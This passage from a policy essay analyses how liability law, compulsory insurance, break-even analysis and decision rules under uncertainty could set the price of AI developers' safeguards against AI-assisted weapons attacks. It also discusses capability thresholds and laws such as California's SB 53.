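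A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would save the public $500 million a year but the developer only $25 million, so the developer would be better off without it. The developer would also have little reason to buy insurance above $50 billion, since the extra cover would protect other people and not its shareholders.

A developer with a high stock-market value could still have this problem. Most of that value comes from expected future profits, and those profits might disappear once the public learned that the developer's model had helped cause a disaster.

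### Weil's proposals

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers of the most dangerous systems be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Courts would also award punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) when a smaller accident showed that the developer had risked a catastrophe too large for it to pay for. The developer would then pay for the uninsurable risk while it was still solvent.

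In the example above, the developer escapes $950 million of expected harm a year. Suppose a near miss, such as a failed attack that does $100 million of damage, has a 10% chance of happening each year. To make up the difference, the court would have to add

punitive damages = $950 million / 0.10 = $9.5 billion

to each near miss. The developer could pay that. If near misses had only a 1% annual chance, the sum would be $95 billion, which is almost twice what the developer is worth. So the method works only for dangers that give fairly frequent warnings. Cyberattacks probably do. The first serious sign of an engineered pandemic might be the pandemic itself.

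The court would also need the $950 million figure that a tax authority could not find, and that figure depends on the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened. The court would have some advantage, because a near miss provides evidence about how the safeguards failed, but it would still be guessing about the worst case. American courts might also refuse to award so much. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional, and $9.5 billion is 95 times the $100 million of damage.

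Weil's other main remedy is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. This could make a developer care about losses above its own wealth, because the insurer would charge for them. Shavell's analysis shows that this depends on whether the insurer can check the developer's precautions and so offer a lower premium for better ones. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, and insurance may make the developer less careful than before.

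The amount of compulsory cover would be hard to choose. Developers could meet a $50 million requirement today, but the policy would pay 0.005% of a $1 trillion loss. A $100 billion requirement would be closer to the size of the possible loss, but no developer could find that much cover, so the law would amount to a ban. A legislature might want to ban some models, but it should do so openly rather than through an insurance requirement that developers cannot meet.

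### Proving that the model caused the attack

Even a rich developer pays only if the victims can show that its model contributed to their loss. American civil courts usually require them to show that the loss would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's conduct. Suppose a model raises the annual chance of a $10 billion attack from 1% to 1.5%. If an attack happens and there is no other evidence, the probability that it would not have happened without the model is one third (0.5/1.5). The developer therefore pays nothing, although it added $50 million a year to the expected loss. If the model instead raised the chance to 3%, that probability would be two thirds (2/3). The developer would then pay for the whole attack, at an expected cost of $300 million a year, although it added only $200 million a year to the expected loss.

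Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by 1.42. That would imply a probability of about 30% that AI caused a given loss, which is too low to hold developers liable. Righetti's figures, in which AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000, would imply a probability of 86%, and developers would be liable for the entire loss.

Some legal scholars favour proportional liability, under which a defendant pays for the share of the harm that it probably caused. In the 1.5% case, the developer would pay a third of $10 billion after an attack. Its expected cost would be 1.5% of $3.33 billion, or $50 million a year, which equals the expected harm it added. The court would need to know only the actual damage and the ratio by which the model raised the risk, which is easier to study than the risk itself. But the developer would still have to estimate the chance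 of an attack when deciding how much to spend on safeguards, and if it thought the chance was close to zero, it would ignore the threat of a lawsuit.

In a real case there might be better evidence, such as a record of the attacker's conversations. A company that runs a model on its own servers may keep such records, while an open model on a private computer may leave none. The rule could therefore put a developer that monitors its model's use more closely at greater risk of losing in court. Its lawyers would also argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause. In September 2026 British Columbia accused OpenAI of failing to warn police about threats made on its platform before the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. That case may help show how far a developer is legally responsible for a user's violence.

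Congress could settle some of these questions. *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* (McCarty, 2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would treat AI more like a product whose maker is responsible for it. But product liability law fits best when one company makes the product and one customer uses it.

In AI-enabled biology, one company may supply the model, another may make the biological material and a third may run the experiment, as Daniel Irowa-Omoregie and Jake Jordan point out in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, published in October 2026. The developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows the purpose of the project, and the laboratory controls the work, but none of them sees all of it. An infection can also cross borders and keep spreading after the laboratory has stopped,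 so victims may not know which country's courts to use or which insurer should pay.

Each obvious rule for assigning liability among companies that contributed to a catastrophic loss has a drawback. Nuclear law makes the operator solely responsible. If AI law did the same to developers, victims would know whom to sue, but a company that makes DNA would have less reason to check suspicious orders. If every company were liable for the whole loss, each would have a reason to be careful, but victims would mostly sue the richest one. Dividing the loss by contribution would be fairest, but the court would have to estimate what each company added, which is at least as hard as dividing the risk among several AI models.

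### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope insurers would act as private inspectors. An insurer could test a model before covering it, charge less for good safeguards and refuse the worst risks. Insurers already test some AI systems before selling a policy, which gives outsiders a rough audit of the technology.

Cyber insurance is the closest existing test of this hope, and its record is mixed. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, many insurers began to require basic protections such as a second step at login. But in 2021 researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that insurance had done less for security than governments had hoped. Insurers often lacked good data, and those that demanded too much could lose customers to less demanding rivals. *Biological weapons researchers were using AI* (Rosanes, 2026) cites figures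 from the broker Lockton showing that average cyber premiums fell by about 11% in 2025 while incidents became more frequent. The fall shows that competition can lower premiums while attacks are increasing, but it does not prove that insurers were careless, because better defences may have made each incident cheaper.

Insurance has a better record on safety in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, and their mutual insurer made membership a condition of cover. Operators have a reason to take the inspections seriously, because an accident at one badly run plant could cost every operator up to $166 million for each reactor it owns. But government inspectors also watch the plants closely, so nobody can say how much of the improvement in safety came from insurance.

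A nuclear insurer also has much more evidence for estimating risk than an AI insurer would. Reactors change slowly, and engineers have decades of records on pumps and valves. An AI developer may replace its model several times during one policy. The insurer would have to test each new version, which would take much the same staff and access that a tax authority would need.

The premium itself would give developers only a weak reason to improve. For the $1 billion layer, a developer that cut the annual chance of a catastrophe by 90%, from 1% to 0.1%, would reduce its premium by only 14%, from $95 million to $81.5 million. The insurer's losses are also capped at the policy limit. With a $50 million policy, it loses the same amount whether an attack costs $50 million or $1 trillion, so it will concentrate on the frequent, small losses. Some safeguards, such as banning users who repeatedly make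 dangerous requests, might prevent both small and catastrophic losses, but others, such as checking a chatbot's legal advice, prevent only small ones.

Leading AI developers could copy the nuclear operators and promise to contribute after a disaster involving any one company's model. If five companies each pledged $10 billion, they would raise $50 billion, which is again only 5% of a $1 trillion loss. But each would have $10 billion at stake in its rivals' safeguards, and would understand those safeguards better than any insurer. The companies would have to share secrets to inspect each other's safeguards, and regulators would have to make sure they did not also fix prices. A developer that gives its model away and has little money would have no reason to join.

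## Choosing without an agreed probability

Tax officials, insurers and rival developers who inspect one another all have to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost, and none of them has an agreed probability of attack to work from. Break-even analysis lets them start from the cost instead. The analyst works out the break-even probability, which is the lowest probability of harm at which a safeguard is worth buying:

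break-even probability = annual cost / (loss × share of the risk removed).

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the annual chance of a $1 trillion loss. It pays for itself if the chance without it is above $100 million / ($1 trillion × 0.5), which is 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. An expert who puts the chance at 0.1% and another who puts it at 1% can both support the safeguard without agreeing on the probability.

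### How American agencies use it

American agencies have used this method for terrorism rules because they can add up what a checkpoint costs but cannot count the attacks it prevents. In Circular A-4, its 2003 guide to weighing regulations, the White House budget office recommends the method for benefits that an agency cannot express in dollars. The office replaced the guide in 2023 and restored the 2003 version in early 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

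The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) applied the method to airport body scanners, which can find explosives that a metal detector misses. TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) puts their cost at about $205 million a year. To pay for themselves, the scanners would have to prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. These figures imply direct losses of roughly $1.1 billion to $4.8 billion per attack. TSA left out the wider damage to the economy, so the scanners could pay for themselves even if they prevented attacks less often.

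The break-even figures do not show whether the scanners prevent attacks often enough to justify their cost. The cost was also uncertain, though it should have been easier to estimate. TSA first estimated $296 million a year, then cut that by almost a third, mostly because it recounted the staff hours.

An analyst can also calculate what share of the risk a rule must remove to justify its cost. Willis and LaTourrette (2008), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit‐Cost Analysis*, did this for a rule requiring people entering the United States by land to show a passport or similar document. A commercial risk model gave them expected terrorism losses of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued casualties. At those losses, the rule had to cut the risk by 7% to 13%. If the true losses were half as large, it would have to cut the risk by 14%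 to 26%.

The border agency hoped to move beyond break-even analysis, and in 2011 RAND helped run a workshop for it on alternatives. The participants advised the agency to keep the method and describe more fully how each rule would stop an attack. They also pointed out that when nobody can know the probability, break-even analysis and ordinary cost-benefit analysis use the same information. The only difference is that break-even analysis leaves the probability as a variable.

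### What it leaves to judgment

The 0.02% depends on the other two numbers in the formula, and neither is well known for weapons attacks. For the same $100 million safeguard, the break-even probabilities are:

| Loss from an attack | Safeguard removes half the risk | Safeguard removes 5% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| $100 billion | 0.2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 2% | 20% |

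Someone still has to judge whether the real chance is above the break-even figure of 0.02% a year. Parry and colleagues' panel gave a median forecast of 0.3% a year for an outbreak, which is well above break-even, but at least a quarter of the panel gave forecasts below 0.02%. The forecasts also included laboratory accidents and attacks without AI. If a safeguard on one AI model affected only a twentieth of the 0.3%, the relevant chance would be 0.015%, just below break-even.

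Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, is the best-known advocate of the method. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), he recommends it to agencies that cannot quantify a benefit. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) limits it to what he calls bounded uncertainty. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, an agency should adopt it, even if nobody knows where in that range the benefits fall. But if the benefits could be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, the agency cannot decide by comparing them with the cost.

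In *Breaking Bad?*, Daniel Farber (2014), a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that agencies can find reliable bounds. Agencies use break-even analysis when they know too little to make a single estimate, and he sees no reason to expect them to do much better at estimating the highest and lowest values. He thinks officials will leave out the worst cases because of groupthink, optimism and years of approving projects without a disaster. His examples include the failure to foresee that a tsunami could cause reactor meltdowns.

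Farber also warns against asking only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that the annual probability of the $1 trillion loss is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The probability is very likely below the break-even point of 0.02%, so the official might reject the safeguard. But the average probability is 0.109%, more than five times the break-even point, and the safeguard would save $545 million a year in expected losses. An agency can avoid this mistake by comparing the average with the break-even point, but this requires the kind of estimate that break-even analysis was meant to avoid.

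### Jones's estimate for human extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, made a related calculation for a different harm, the chance that AI kills everyone. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the two scenarios Jones considers. In one, someone uses a virus designed with AI, an extreme case of the weapons risk. In the other, the AI itself destroys humanity.

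In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts by valuing a statistical life at $10 million. At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. He compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output as they faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

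Jones's main case has a single 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If Jones counts one future generation as large as today's population, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of output a year.

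Jones does not claim to know these inputs, so he ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values. The extinction risk, for example, could be anything from 0% to 2%, with every value equally likely. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output a year and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. But it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

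The zero results show that the model has its own break-even point. With the other values as in the main case, spending nothing is best if the risk over the decade is below about 0.25%. Jones drew the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, so most of his runs were above that point. If he had instead treated each tenfold range between 0.001% and 1% as equally likely, the best spending would probably have been zero in most runs.

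The 8.1% average also comes from 10 million runs in which the planner knows the true values and picks the best amount for them. A government has to pick one amount without knowing those values, and the average may not be its best choice.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls the paper "admirably bold" but questions what the money would buy. During the pandemic, people knew what the precautions were and what they cost. In his *Discussion* of the paper, Lashkari points out that many proposals for making AI safer would also slow its development, so their cost is hard to separate from the benefits of AI. For scale, he notes that all American investment in AI was only about 1% of output when he wrote.

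Jones's percentage cannot be used as the rate of a weapons tax, because he estimates what a whole society should spend to prevent extinction from any AI cause, while the tax would charge one developer for the harm its model adds. But his method could help a government decide how much to spend on defences, as long as the government publishes the simulation runs that produced a figure of zero along with the average.

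### One safeguard under competing rules

When experts' estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, a government needs a rule for choosing between them. For the same $100 million safeguard, three experts might put the annual chance of the $1 trillion loss at 0.001%, 0.1% and 1%.

| Annual chance of the loss | Expected saving | Total expected cost without the safeguard | Total expected cost with it |
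|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $5 million | $10 million | $105 million |
| 0.1% | $500 million | $1 billion | $600 million |
| 1% | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5.1 billion |

The total expected cost includes the price of the safeguard. Buying the safeguard loses $95 million a year if the lowest estimate is right and gains $4.9 billion if the highest is.

**Averaging.** The simplest rule gives each estimate the same weight. The average saving is $1.8 billion a year, so the government buys the safeguard. Sunstein calls equal weights essentially arbitrary, because having no reason to favour one estimate is not evidence that the estimates are equally likely. For this safeguard, though, the weights hardly matter, because the most pessimistic expert's estimate justifies buying it under almost any weights. If the only two possibilities were 0.001% and 1%, the safeguard would be worth buying as long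 as the 1% estimate had at least about a 2% chance of being right.

**Worst-case expected utility.** The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that needs no weights and fits the caution people show with Ellsberg's urn. The government lists every set of probabilities it considers plausible, works out the expected result of each option under each of them, and judges the option by the worst. In symbols, it chooses the option a that maximises

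min over plausible p of [expected utility of a under p].

The worst expected cost is $10 billion without the safeguard and $5.1 billion with it, so the government buys the safeguard. Lashkari suggests rewriting Jones's problem in this form. The main objection is that the rule ignores every estimate except the worst, even if 99 out of 100 experts reject that estimate. The choice then depends on who decides which probabilities count as plausible.

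**Minimax regret.** Leonard Savage suggested comparing options by regret, the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost. Under this rule, the government picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. The maximum is $95 million if it buys the safeguard and $4.9 billion if it refuses, so it buys the safeguard.

This rule has a flaw: adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the developer could also release the model without any restrictions, which would bring $10 billion a year in extra benefits but make the catastrophe ten times as likely. If the lowest estimate is right, unrestricted release is now by far the best option. Refusing the safeguard then causes $9.91 billion of regret and buying it causes $10.005 billion, because refusing saves the $95 million. The government rejects unrestricted release, which could cause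 $84.9 billion of regret. But it now also rejects the safeguard, which it would have bought if unrestricted release had not been an option.

All of these rules favour the $100 million safeguard when the government's only choice is to buy or refuse it. They differ much more on the highest annual cost worth paying, which is closer to what a tax authority needs to know.

| Rule | Two lower estimates only | All three estimates | With a fourth estimate of 10% |
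|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | $253 million | $1.8 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Worst-case expected utility | $500 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Minimax regret | $253 million | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |

When applied to the same three estimates, the rules give results that differ by less than a factor of three, while adding or removing one pessimistic estimate changes the result by a factor of seven to ten. A government should therefore worry more about which estimates it includes than about which rule it uses.

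**Robust decision making.** Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed an approach that tries to avoid relying on a single list of probabilities. Analysts test each option against a large number of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and try to design a better one. Suppose they combine the three probabilities with three guesses about how much of the risk the safeguard removes (50%, 10% or 1%). Of the nine combinations, three give a clear gain, two break even and four give a loss. The safeguard fails whenever the chance is 0.001%, and also when the chance is 0.1% and it removes only 1% of the risk.

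The analysts might then suggest spending $10 million first and the rest if a trial shows that the safeguard works. This is more useful than a verdict on the original plan, because the government learns what it needs to find out. But the approach does not produce a price, and someone still has to decide how many failures are acceptable. Counting the futures in which an option succeeds would treat all futures as equally likely, which is the arbitrary step in averaging.

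### When tiny chances decide everything

Vast losses make it even harder to choose which estimates to admit. If an analyst values human extinction at $80 quadrillion and admits a 1-in-10-million annual chance that a model leads to it, the expected loss is $8 billion a year, and a safeguard that halves that chance is worth $4 billion. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, the safeguard is worth $4 million. No test or survey can distinguish between these two chances, but a $100 million safeguard is worth buying only if the higher one is right.

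Adding future generations makes this worse. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, say that one common argument from the vast number of future people goes too far, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now to reduce the risk of extinction. They argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on it, but that ordinary cost-benefit analysis still supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

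One answer is to ignore far-fetched threats. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, would apply a precautionary rule only to realistic ones. This is sensible, and everyone does something like it in ordinary life, but deciding which threats are realistic requires a rough judgment about probability. A developer and a regulator who disagree about a 1-in-a-million chance would still disagree about whether to count it as realistic.

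### Precaution

People who distrust all of these calculations often appeal to a precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle requires anyone whose activity might be dangerous to prove that it is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls this version "literally paralyzing" because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, releasing a model with extensive knowledge of biology might help an attacker, but withholding it from the public might delay a vaccine, so the principle would forbid both.

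Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, accepts a narrower version of the precautionary principle. He supports precautions against worst-case scenarios that could be catastrophic, partly because politicians tend to delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. The weapons risk fits that description well.

The maximin rule is simpler and more extreme. It ignores probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The $100 million safeguard halves the chance of a $1 trillion loss but does not eliminate it, so that loss remains the worst outcome whether or not the government buys the safeguard. Buying it makes the worst outcome $100 million worse, so a government following maximin would refuse. It would adopt only a measure that made the catastrophe impossible, and withholding one model would not do that while attackers could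 use others.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation but finds it attractive in special circumstances, such as when nobody can assign probabilities. In his 2024 article, he discusses the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin suited situations where people cannot judge the probabilities, care little about gains above a safe minimum, and would find the worst outcome of the alternatives unacceptable.

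These conditions separate two kinds of AI safeguard fairly well. If a chatbot refuses to help anyone make a known weapon, the public loses almost nothing of value, so precaution is easy to justify. If a developer withholds a model that could help cure diseases, the public may lose a great deal that it cares about. A government would then have to weigh that loss against the danger, and it would again need probabilities to do so.

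### Acting before the evidence is clear

AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds, which do not put a price on risk. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. In its April 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI set one at the point where a model could give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to create a known biological or chemical threat. The framework was meant to prevent severe harm. OpenAI defined this as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not specify how likely the harm had to be.

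Both OpenAI and Anthropic have applied safeguards before they were sure that a model had reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. Two months later OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was no longer acting on uncertainty and judged that its model could help someone who had basic training.

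This practice resembles worst-case expected utility, since the developer acts on the most worrying reading of the evidence that it considers plausible. It makes sense when the safeguards are cheap, because repeating an inconclusive test can take months, and an attacker could use an unprotected model in the meantime. The precaution was limited, though, as both companies released their models and treated the worst case as a reason to add filters rather than to withhold the models.

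"We cannot rule it out" also becomes less informative as models improve. If developers cannot rule out the danger for any new model, the threshold no longer separates models that need more protection from those that don't. Laboratory trials are too slow and too small to restore the distinction quickly. Developers also choose their own tests and decide how much evidence is enough, which is one reason Anterola and colleagues want common minimum standards.

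### Catastrophe in law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, including expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

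New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, defined "critical harm" slightly differently, as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

Both definitions imply a rough dollar value per person harmed, though neither puts a price on AI risk. California treats 50 deaths or serious injuries as equivalent to $1 billion in damage, or $20 million per person. New York's original figures came to $10 million per person, about what American agencies use for a statistical life. The legislators may not have intended this comparison and probably wanted round numbers that would exclude ordinary accidents.

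California's definition also gives no number for a "material" risk. A developer that believes the annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.001% might call it immaterial, while a critic who believes it is 1% would call it enormous. The law usefully requires developers to explain their reasoning in public, but it does not specify how a court should decide between the two estimates.

The European Union comes closer to asking for numbers. Developers who sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk from their most capable models, including the risk of weapons attacks. But they can give the estimate as a range of percentages and damage in euros, or as a label such as "moderate". Paté-Cornell's objection to such labels applies here. Developers also define their own acceptable level of risk.

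The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid states to develop or stockpile these weapons. Nobody had to calculate an expected loss first, because a ban would sacrifice almost no legitimate use. The chemical treaty still permits toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, so inspectors have to judge what a factory's operators intend to do with them.

An AI model is more like a factory that could make weapons than like a weapon itself. Governments can forbid people to use AI to build weapons, and helping someone build one is already a crime in many countries. But banning an act does not settle how much to spend on preventing it. Cities still have to decide how many police officers to hire even though murder is illegal. Similarly, a government that banned AI-assisted weapons would still have to decide how much to inconvenience millions of harmless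 users to prevent them.

### The price a threshold implies

Supporters of thresholds can argue that thresholds avoid putting a false price on the risk. Experts who cannot agree on the annual chance of an attack may still agree that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step. A developer can act on that finding the same week, without waiting for anyone to put a monetary value on a million deaths. Requiring a minimum level of safety can also work better than charging developers for a lack of it when the damage rises sharply at a known point.

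Every threshold implies a price for the risk, because the safeguards it requires cost money. Suppose a model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards that cost $100 million a year and halve the expected loss. Anyone who requires them on economic grounds is treating the expected loss as at least $200 million a year. If they exempt a second model that falls just short of the threshold, they are treating its expected loss as less than $200 million, even though the two models might differ by only a few correct answers on a test.

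The implied price can be very high without anyone noticing. Suppose a stricter threshold kept a model off the market and cost the public $5 billion a year in lost medicine and science. It would make economic sense only if the model's expected harm were at least $5 billion a year. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model would have to raise the annual chance of one by at least half a percentage point. A regulator should reconsider the threshold if that figure seems absurd, and otherwise be willing to defend the figure in public.

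Some people would say that they do not set thresholds by weighing costs. A developer may add safeguards to protect its reputation or comply with a law, so its spending may reveal little about how it judges the danger. Others believe that a company has no right to expose strangers to a serious risk of mass death for profit, whatever the benefits. This moral position is reasonable, and it explains why few people want to put a price on chemical weapons. It works less well for AI safeguards, because nearly all of them reduce a risk without removing it, so someone has to decide when to stop adding more.

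The implied price is also only as accurate as the estimate of how much risk the safeguard removes. If the safeguard removes 5% of the risk instead of half, the same $100 million implies an expected loss of at least $2 billion a year. A government could still use these figures to look for inconsistencies in its decisions without knowing the probability of an attack. If it requires one developer to spend $100 million to halve a risk but lets another skip a $10 million filter that would halve the same risk, at least one of those decisions is probably wrong.
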